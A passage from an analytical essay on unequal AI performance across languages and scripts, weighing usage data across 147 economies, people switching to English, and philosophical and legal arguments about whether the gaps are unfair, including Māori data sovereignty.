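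Imperfect chatbots can still leave voters better informed. The UK's AI Security Institute found that people who looked up political issues with a chatbot learned about as much as people who used a search engine, but it did not compare languages. A Spanish speaker in the United States might gain more than an English speaker if official information is harder to find in Spanish, or might gain less because the chatbot's answers are worse in Spanish.

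### AI use in 147 economies

Researchers can't grade AI answers for people who don't use AI, but they can compare how many people use it in different countries. Misra and colleagues did this for 147 economies in the study mentioned earlier for its claim that only new datasets can help low-resource languages. They sorted languages into high-, mid- and low-resource groups by the amount of web text and how well models perform in them, then labelled each country by its dominant language. In 2025, 9.9 percent of working-age people in low-resource-language countries used AI, compared with 21.3 percent elsewhere.

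Low-resource-language countries also tend to be poorer and have less internet access, which would reduce AI use whatever language people spoke. To account for this, Misra and colleagues gave more weight to the comparison countries that most resembled these countries in income per person, access to electricity and the internet, and age structure. They estimated that 12.1 percent of people in the low-resource-language countries would use AI without the language disadvantage, compared with an actual 10.0 percent.

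That 2.1-point gap is about a fifth of the countries' actual level of use, which is how the study gets its headline figure of 20 percent. It is also less than a fifth of the original 11.4-point gap. On these estimates, most of the difference in AI use is associated with income, infrastructure and age, not language.

The researchers calculated the gap in four ways:

| Method | Estimated gap (points) | 95 percent interval |
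|---|---|---|
| Weighted model for percentages (main result) | 2.07 | 0.38 to 3.76 |
| Weighting alone | 2.32 | 0.75 to 3.89 |
| Weighting combined with a prediction model | 1.69 | −0.09 to 3.48 |
| Ordinary regression | 1.88 | −0.01 to 3.77 |

All four estimates are in the same direction, but two of the intervals include zero. After weighting, the comparison group carried only as much information as about 21 equally weighted countries. For 2024, the main method gave a smaller gap of 1.2 points, which could also have been zero. Misra and colleagues call language a significant, independent barrier to AI use. Such a barrier is likely given these results, but its size is very uncertain.

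They also do not adjust for literacy or schooling. If people in low-resource-language countries have had less schooling than people in other countries with similar incomes, some of the 2.1 points may reflect schooling rather than the quality of AI in their languages.

#### Labels for countries

Many countries do not fit a single label. Nigeria and Kenya count as high-resource, although many of their people mainly use languages such as Hausa or Kikuyu. Ghana counts as low-resource, although its official language, like theirs, is English. Indonesia also counts as low-resource, even though the study itself classifies Indonesian as a mid-resource language. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that assigning languages to countries is difficult, and report that other rules for doing so gave similar or larger gaps.

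The study also does not separate language from script. Ethiopia and Tanzania have the same label, although Amharic and Swahili use different scripts. The results therefore cannot show whether people in a country avoid AI because it handles their language badly or because it handles their script badly.

#### Estimates of use

The figures for AI use are themselves estimates. Misra, Wang and colleagues explain the method in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. They begin with data from Windows computers whose owners share it with Microsoft, and exclude people who use the computer for less than 90 minutes a month. The basic formula is:

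share of people using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer or tablet × adjustment for mobile use

The adjustment assumes that AI use is split between phones and computers in the same proportion as internet use in general. But in a country where most people have only a phone, those with a Windows computer are probably richer and more likely to know English. The method could miss much of the language barrier that other people face.

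Microsoft had too little data for 36 of the 147 economies, so it used a regional average for them. As a result, Nigeria, Ghana and Niger all have the same figure, 8.71 percent. Nigeria is in the high-resource group and the other two are in the low-resource group, so comparing them cannot show any effect of language. Repeating one number for many countries also makes the evidence look more plentiful than it is, and the uncertainty is probably greater than the intervals in the table indicate.

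Errors in the labels and the regional averages probably make the effect of language look smaller, while not adjusting for schooling may make it look larger. There is no good way to tell from the published results which distortion is larger.

*Measuring AI Diffusion* itself places more emphasis on internet access, concluding that this is the main obstacle in countries where few people are online, rather than a lack of demand. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access among those with their own data, 23 percent of people online used AI, compared with 20 percent in the other economies. In Pakistan, 10 percent of working-age people used AI, but 33 percent of those online did. This fits the finding that language explains only a small part of the gap today. However, language could become a larger part of the obstacle as more people get connected, because those already online may be the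 ones most comfortable in English.

### Better quality and wider use

If poor quality keeps people from using AI, more of them should use it once it improves in their language. South Korea is an example. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that the share of working-age people there who used AI rose from 25.9 percent in the first half of 2025 to 30.7 percent in the second, the largest rise of any country. OpenAI's models had meanwhile become much better at Korean. On questions from the national university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100.

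In 2025, the South Korean government adopted policies to spread AI through schools, workplaces and public services, and a fashion for turning photographs into cartoons with ChatGPT brought in millions of first-time users. Microsoft lists both, along with AI models' better Korean, as causes of the country's growth in AI use, but its data cannot separate the effects of the three.

Use also grew quickly in Japan and Thailand, by 34 and 36 percent between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The report attributes part of the growth in Asia to better performance in local languages. In Japanese, GPT-5 scored 87 percent on a hard knowledge test, 2 points more than in English. But use also grew by about 26 percent in El Salvador, where most people speak Spanish, a language that models already handled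 well. Models became more useful in every language over this period, so some of the growth in Japan would probably have happened without any special improvement in Japanese.

Over the same period, the gap in AI use between richer and poorer parts of the world widened from 9.8 to 12.1 percentage points. The relative gap hardly changed, with people in the richer group about 1.75 times as likely to use AI at the start and 1.79 times as likely at the end. Better performance in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba was not enough to visibly narrow the gap. The report attributes this to limited electricity, internet access and digital skills, which better models cannot fix.

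A stronger test would compare languages in which models improved at different times. If use rose in Amharic-speaking areas soon after models became much better at Amharic, but not in neighbouring areas where models had not improved in the local language, better quality would be the likely cause.

### People who switch to English

Many people can use another language when an AI system works poorly in their own. This reduces what they lose but also hides the problem. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) studied students in Curaçao and Aruba, where people use four languages in daily life. The students mostly used English with a chatbot, although the researchers had expected them to switch languages often.

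The students may have preferred English for this purpose, or doubted that the chatbot could handle their other languages. They may also have used English because the chatbot opened every conversation in it, although the researchers had told them they could reply in another language. The study cannot separate these explanations, but it cites earlier research by Choi and colleagues in which multilingual people avoided languages they did not expect a system to handle.

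Some people would rather mix languages, as they do with friends. In *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (2025), people worked on a map task with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. They generally enjoyed the task when the mixing was predictable, but enjoyed it less and completed it less successfully when the mixing was random or ungrammatical, as in "la fork". A chatbot that accepts mixed language but handles it badly may therefore lead people to use only English.

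Switching to English can still cause misunderstandings. A mother who is fluent in Punjabi and reads some English may get a more accurate answer by asking in English, but she may describe her child's symptoms less precisely and misread part of the reply. Tests that use well-written English questions do not measure these problems, so they would overstate how well English works for her.

Switching to English can also hide demand for other languages from developers. If most people in Curaçao write to a chatbot in English, its developer will see little use of Papiamentu, the island's most widely spoken language, and may spend less on improving the chatbot's Papiamentu. The developer could test how much of this apparent preference for English comes from the chatbot's first message by randomly opening some conversations in Papiamentu and others in English.

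## Whether the inequality is unfair

A large gap between languages may be nobody's fault, while a small one may be a clear wrong. The case for calling the present gaps unfair rests on five premises:

1. Some people get worse service from AI systems because of their language or script.
2. What they lose matters.
3. Nobody can reasonably expect them to avoid the loss themselves.
4. Others could reduce the loss at a reasonable cost.
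5. Some of those others have a duty to do so.

These premises can hold for one person and fail for another. A Somali-speaking parent holding a mistranslated hospital letter has a much stronger complaint than a Serbian programmer who switches to English to ask about code.

### Is the gap closing by itself?

The evidence for the first premise is strong, though English is not always the best-served language. One objection is that the problem is temporary. On translated exam questions, Claude Fable 5.2's Yoruba score is already 98.5 percent of its English score. If developers close the remaining gaps just by building better models, the gaps may be no more unfair than the high price of the first mobile phones.

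But the best evidence of progress comes from languages that have tests. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) reports that of Africa's 2,144 languages, at least 150 have some form of speech recognition, a major benchmark covers 64, and a regional language model serves 20. For most of the others, nobody can say whether the gap is closing.

Marivate expects this problem to get worse, because developers can expand models faster than communities can supply people qualified to judge them. Checking whether a chatbot's advice is accurate, natural and culturally appropriate requires someone who knows the language and its speakers well, and many languages have very few such people with time to spare.

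It is also misleading to say the gap closes by itself, because some of the progress came from people who collected text, translated tests and recorded speech, often as volunteers. A better model in 2029 does not help a patient who gets bad advice in 2026.

The objection does affect what fairness requires, though. If a gap will probably disappear within a year, it makes little sense to spend a lot of money on closing it six months sooner. Warning users and having a person check important answers would be a better use of the money.

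### Poor service compared with none

A Hausa speaker with a mediocre chatbot usually has more help than one with no chatbot. English speakers may get better answers, but that does not make the Hausa answers worse. On this view, nobody has lost anything, and the second premise is false.

Whether that is right depends on what the AI system replaced. If a clinic dismisses its Punjabi-speaking receptionist and installs a chatbot, the relevant comparison for its patients is between the chatbot and the receptionist. A system can also be worse than nothing, for example if it mistranslates a hospital letter and a parent trusts the translation.

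Competition is another exception. Suppose two people apply for the same job, one drafting an application in English and the other in Tamil, and a chatbot improves the English draft much more than the Tamil one. Both applications improve, but the Tamil speaker is now less likely to get the job.

Song and colleagues call the combination of higher prices and lower quality a "double tax" on speakers of low-resource languages. They also describe how language models tend to draw on documents in the language of the question, even when only a few poor ones exist. Someone who asks in Lingala may therefore get an unreliable answer when the same system could have found a good one in French, and they would find this hard to notice.

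Other losses, such as getting a clumsy birthday poem in Hausa, are too trivial to be unjust, so the second premise needs a separate argument for each use. It is easiest to defend for health, law, voting, schooling and work.

Some philosophers would add a loss of respect. *Van Parijsian linguistic justice*, De Schutter and Robichaud's introduction to the philosophical debate on how states should treat language groups, includes dignity among the interests at stake. People's self-respect depends partly on the esteem others give their language. If a government's chatbot works well in English and badly in Māori, even a citizen fluent in both may reasonably feel slighted. This complaint is weaker against a private company's game or photo app, because the company does not speak for the whole political community.

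### Switching to English

Many people could avoid the loss by writing in English. In *Linguistic justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gives the fullest defence of the spread of English as a common language. He thinks a shared language would let people across the world justify their political demands to one another, and would make it politically feasible to redistribute wealth from rich to poor. According to Robichaud, these reasons matter more to him than convenience.

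Van Parijs also thinks it unjust that native speakers get the common language free while everyone else has to learn it. In *Tackling the Anglophones’ free ride*, he proposes that each group should bear the cost in proportion to its benefit. Suppose a common language is worth 60 to English speakers and 40 to everyone else, and the others spend 20 learning it. The total cost is a fifth of the total benefit, so each group should pay a fifth of what it gains, which is 12 for English speakers and 8 for the others. English speakers currently pay nothing, so they would owe 12.

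A similar argument applies to AI. People who learned English as a second language wrote some of the English text that models learn from, so their effort improves the service that native speakers get.

*On the Permissibility of Free-Riding on the Global Lingua Franca* argues that native English speakers owe learners no such debt, because benefiting from a public good without contributing is unfair only if people produced the good cooperatively. Someone who learns English to get a job is not taking part in a joint project with native speakers. This is a serious objection to Van Parijs's bill of 12, but it leaves open whether English speakers should contribute for some other reason, for instance because global justice requires a common language.

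Neither side of this dispute shows that a particular person can be expected to write in English. A mother who cannot read English would find it just as hard to use even if English speakers owed no compensation.

Van Parijs's theory also supports the objection less than it first appears to. According to De Schutter and Robichaud, the theory's second main claim is that every language group is entitled to a territory in which its language is the only official one. Van Parijs defends English for communication across borders, which does not include a mother in Amritsar writing to a clinic in the same city.

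Other philosophers think each state should adopt one shared language, such as the one that gives people the most opportunities. They could more consistently tell the mother to use English, but only after the state had given her a fair chance to learn it.

The third premise is therefore false for a fluent English speaker in Lagos who asks a chatbot for a recipe, but true for people who know no English. For people who can switch to English but will describe a symptom less exactly in it, whether the premise is true depends on how much the lost precision matters.

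### Switching to another script

The equivalent advice about scripts is to write in Latin letters. For a Serbian speaker who reads both alphabets easily, switching takes very little effort, so any complaint about how AI systems handle Cyrillic is minor.

Advice to romanise could harm other people, since models did worse on romanised messages to the Indian maternal health service. Advising users to write in native script instead would still put the burden on them. A program can often convert the text between scripts, so it seems fair to expect the developer to act first.

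The advice looks more reasonable if a community already had a well-supported script and adopted a new one. Solomana Kanté devised N'Ko in 1949 for the Manding languages, and two brothers, Ibrahima and Abdoulaye Barry, devised Adlam for Fula in the 1980s. People could already write these languages in Latin or Arabic letters. Many philosophers think justice should correct for bad luck but not for the results of people's own choices, and they might say that N'Ko readers chose their disadvantage.

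That reply has several problems. A child who learns to read in N'Ko did not choose the script, and nobody in 1949 could have taken chatbots into account. The inventors also had good reasons, since existing spellings often represented the sounds of these languages poorly. Most importantly, the people who chose N'Ko's letters did not choose to have developers leave those letters out of their tokenizers, an omission that would take little to fix.

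Choice can still affect how urgent a claim is. An adult who reads Bambara comfortably in Latin letters but prefers N'Ko has a weaker claim to scarce money than someone who reads only N'Ko. Hobbyists who invent a script this year for fifty friends have almost no claim.

Sometimes a government chooses the script. Kazakhstan has planned a move from Cyrillic to Latin letters, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse on Kazakh exam questions in Latin script than in Cyrillic. Pupils who have to use the new alphabet are not responsible for that difference, but the government is at least partly responsible, and it could publish its schoolbooks and laws in Latin script for developers to use.

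### The cost of serving a small language

Suppose it costs $500,000 to record speakers, translate tests and pay people to check a model's answers. That is one cent per speaker for a language with 50 million speakers, but $50 per speaker for a language with 10,000, many of whom probably also speak a larger language. The fourth premise seems doubtful for the smaller language.

Van Parijs's rule of sharing costs in proportion to benefits helps a little. If a multilingual model is a shared good, all its users should help pay for it, so the small community need not pay $50 a head. However, the rule only divides a cost and does not show that the cost is worth paying. If each of the 10,000 speakers would gain $20 worth of help, the total benefit is $200,000, well below the $500,000 bill.

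The resources needed depend heavily on what people want to build. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by Telkom University, describes a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect of Māori. Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng of the University of Waikato made it from 7 hours and 45 minutes of recordings, although the usual advice is to have hundreds of hours. The voice had a word error rate of 6.78 percent. When 68 fluent speakers tried to tell it from a human voice, they were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

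A voice that reads text aloud is far simpler than a chatbot, so this result does not mean that a full language model is affordable for 10,000 people. But it shows that the price of the most expensive option is a weak reason to build nothing.

Whether the inequality is unfair also depends on the language's history. Kukutai (2024) notes that New Zealand's government suppressed the Māori language for many decades before efforts to revive it began in the 1970s. A government that reduced the number of people who speak and write a language cannot fairly cite their small number as a reason not to help them. This gives speakers a claim against that government, but a much weaker one against a company in California.

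### How much equality fairness requires

Even if someone should reduce the gap, it is unclear how far. Reuben Binns, in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), asks whether a fair system gives everyone an equal chance of a benefit or does the least harm to the people who are worst off. Four standards are worth comparing:

- Equality: the gap between groups should be as small as possible.
- Maximin: the worst-served group should do as well as possible.
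- Priority: a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, but benefits to better-off people also count.
- Sufficiency: everyone should have good enough service, and differences above that level do not matter.

Suppose a system scores 0.90 in English and 0.60 in Punjabi, and that 0.70 is good enough. In the first case, its developer raises the English score to 0.95 and leaves the Punjabi score unchanged. In the second, the developer replaces the system with one that scores 0.50 in both languages. In the third, a funder can raise the score for a language with 10,000 speakers from 0.30 to 0.50 or, for the same money, raise the score for a language with 50 million speakers from 0.60 to 0.70.

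| Standard | Only English improves | Both fall to 0.50 | Which language to fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | worse | better | the small one |
| Maximin | better, but only as a tie-break | worse | the small one |
| Priority | better | worse | the large one |
| Sufficiency | no difference | worse | the large one |

The second test is an example of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then a change that makes people more equal by harming some and helping nobody is an improvement in at least one way, which many people find absurd. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell, in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), argue that common fairness measures for AI have this fault in practice. In one of their examples, a developer can equalise the accuracy of a cancer screening test by making it miss more cancers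 in the group it serves better, which saves no lives.

Levelling down happens in language technology as well. The MYTE encoding, for example, made text lengths more equal across languages but longer on average.

Defenders of equality have two good replies. They can say that equality is one value among several, so the levelled-down system is better in one respect but much worse overall. Or they can follow a distinction Parfit drew and object to inequality only when it results from wrongdoing. They would then have no reason to welcome a system that fails everyone, but would still have reason to object if a developer ignored Punjabi out of contempt for its speakers.

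The first test, in which only English improves, seems harmless if the improvement took no resources that could have helped other languages, but this is rarely the case. If the same engineers could have raised the Punjabi score from 0.60 to 0.70, then maximin, priority and sufficiency all favour that use of their time. The developer's allocation of limited resources seems unfair, and one can object to it without wishing the English score were lower.

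The test with 10,000 speakers is the hardest. Speakers of the small language would gain 0.20 each, or 2,000 in total, while the 50 million speakers of the large one would gain 0.10 each, or 5 million in total. Priority would favour the small language only if each unit of benefit to its speakers counted more than 2,500 times as much. Maximin would favour the small language however small the gain, which is too extreme for someone deciding how to spend public money.

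Sufficiency favours the large language here only because the threshold for "good enough" is 0.70. If it were 0.50, the large language would already meet it, and the money should go to the small one. The threshold therefore needs its own justification, and it should differ between uses. A system that sorts medical emergencies needs a much higher score than one that suggests film titles. Song and colleagues likewise want developers to define measurable thresholds for claiming that they support a language.

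The approach that best fits these cases is to set a minimum level of performance for each high-stakes use, then give priority to the worse off in spending what is left. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell similarly propose replacing equal rates with minimum rates of performance for every group. Strict equality still makes sense where people compete, as job applicants do, or where a state has promised equal status to its official languages. Even there, raising the lower score is better than reducing the higher one.

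### What companies and governments owe

A Finnish newspaper does not wrong people who read only Swedish. By the same reasoning, an AI company may sell an English chatbot without owing anything to people who don't know English, and the fifth premise would be false.

This is a good defence of a company that openly offers its product only in English, but a poor one of a company whose chatbot accepts questions in Khmer and replies fluently with wrong answers. Customers can reasonably take a fluent reply as a sign that the product works in their language. The company should test how well it works in each language, publish the results and warn people where it is unreliable. It should also make sure that a request in Khmer does not produce dangerous advice that it would have prevented in English. These duties come from ordinary honesty and care, and none requires a company to serve every language.

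A company that trained its model on a community's text may owe that community more, because it has profited from the community's work. How much more is unclear. Any one small language makes up a tiny share of a model's training data, and its share of the profit is probably tiny too.

Governments cannot use the newspaper's defence. De Schutter and Robichaud cite the philosopher Will Kymlicka's argument that a state can replace a religious oath in court with a secular one, but must still run the court in some language. A government that buys a chatbot for its benefits office has likewise made a language policy, even if nobody discussed it. If the chatbot fails in a language that many claimants speak, the office owes them a person who can help.

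Governments are also better placed than companies to fund AI work on languages that will never be profitable. Stanford HAI recommends subsidised computing, funding for research on low-resource data, and projects in which the communities help create the results and even own them.

#### Discrimination and language-access law

The law makes roughly the same division. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids organisations that receive federal money to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. It does not mention language, but in *Lau v. Nichols* (1974) the Supreme Court found that San Francisco's schools had violated the rules by giving Chinese-speaking pupils no help with English. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about driving tests that Alabama offered only in English, the court ruled that private individuals cannot sue under Title VI over unequal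 effects that nobody intended. Most gaps in AI systems are unintended.

The federal rule for healthcare, section 92.201 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, is more specific. It requires providers that receive federal money to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English meaningful access, and it requires a person to review important machine-translated documents. These duties fall on the provider, not the company that made the translation tool, and "reasonable steps" requires much less than equal accuracy in every language.

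Some countries go further. South Africa's constitution lists language among the grounds on which neither the state nor private persons may unfairly discriminate. A Zulu speaker who complained about a chatbot would still have to persuade a court that its poorer service in Zulu was unfair, which would raise most of the questions above.

### Communities that do not want parity

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people want AI systems to work as well in their language as in English, but some reject this aim. Bird (2022), in *Local Languages, Third Spaces, and other High-Resource Scenarios*, objects to placing all languages on one scale, where the poorly resourced ones need to catch up. He distinguishes standardised languages, local languages and contact languages, which people use with outsiders. Someone who speaks a local language with family and a contact language at the clinic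 may not want a chatbot in the local language.

If so, a low score in the local language causes that person no loss, and the second premise fails. A better system in the contact language might help them far more. This does not apply to Hausa, Amharic or Punjabi, which millions of people read, write and use in public life. Some speakers of small languages also want AI in their own language, so developers have to ask them rather than assume they don't.

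#### Fluent Māori without permission

An AI system can work well in a language and still draw objections from its speakers. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all write the standard form of Māori fluently. Their developers achieved this by using text and audio from Māori communities and academics without their permission. Keegan objects that Māori people had no say in how companies used the material and do not own the results. A benchmark would not capture this objection because it would measure only how well the systems perform in Māori.

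Keegan and Eng therefore did not release their synthetic voice publicly. Under ordinary intellectual property law, the voice belongs to Ngaringi Katipa, who recorded it. Keegan says that from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective, and he is discussing guardianship with the three tribes Katipa is affiliated with. The University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* reports his view that Māori should take responsibility for building their own technologies. On this view, a foreign company's main duty is to ask before taking anything, and it has no duty to build a better Māori chatbot.

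Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has put similar ideas into practice. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that Te Hiku trains its models only on material people agreed to contribute, including about 1,000 hours of recordings, and that contributors keep ownership. Its licence forbids uses such as discrimination, but these terms may be hard to enforce. B2B News' *Treasury put Treaty obligations on the balance sheet* cites a 2024 report that New Zealand law could not protect Te Hiku's database.

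#### Epistemic injustice

Another criticism is that systems lose meaning when they treat other languages as versions of English. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) traces uneven performance partly to research methods that disregard what language communities need. Swahili speakers, for example, count the hours from dawn, so "hour two of the morning" is eight o'clock. A chatbot that translates "give the medicine at two" word for word tells a parent the wrong time. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice, but translating between them through English can lose the distinction.

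Critics describe such failures as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wrongs done to people as knowers. One form, hermeneutical injustice, occurs when a society lacks the shared concepts people need to make sense of an experience. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that the mismatch between a language's many speakers and its small digital presence is a direct source of this injustice.

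Applying the term here seems hasty, because Swahili speakers have the concepts and understand one another perfectly well when they talk about time and rice. The term fits better if an institution comes to rely on a machine that cannot express their concepts, so that a court or a doctor never fully understands what they say. In that case, adding more translated English text could raise a model's test score without correcting the injustice.

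#### Control and access

Community control of language data can conflict with improving AI systems for speakers. Marivate supports licences that let communities keep ownership of their data, but accepts that these take time and trust, which slows dataset growth. In *Addressing Historical and Contemporary Inequalities in Low-Resource Languages*, Antonijević Ubois (2026) interviewed ten scholars and practitioners about Serbian and found that restrictive copyright was one barrier to building better technology. Serbian developers want easier access to text, whereas Te Hiku needs stronger protection for its recordings.

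The difference may lie in who holds the rights. Copyright usually belongs to authors and publishers, who can keep a Serbian novel from researchers without consulting other Serbian speakers. Copyright also gives a Māori tribe no control over recordings of its elders unless the tribe holds the rights to them. Copyright reform could help both groups by making published text easier to study and giving communities more say over material they consider collective.

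Control also requires someone who can speak for the community. Māori tribes have recognised governing bodies, and Kukutai describes New Zealand's circumstances as favourable to Indigenous data rights. Mathieson (2026) reports in *Indigenous storage network offers Māori online data sovereignty* that a tribal data organisation is setting up its own storage network. Punjabi speakers have no comparable representatives. They live in several countries, write in different scripts and disagree on many other issues. For such languages, individual consent, fair pay for contributors and public oversight are more realistic than community control.

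If a community decides through a legitimate process not to share its data, and models stay poor in its language as a result, the developer has not done it an injustice. But some members may disagree with the decision. A young Māori speaker, for example, might prefer a good commercial chatbot now to a tribal one in ten years. The community's refusal determines what outsiders may take from the collective archive, but that speaker still has a claim to decent public services in Māori, which the government can provide through human staff while the tribe builds its own system.
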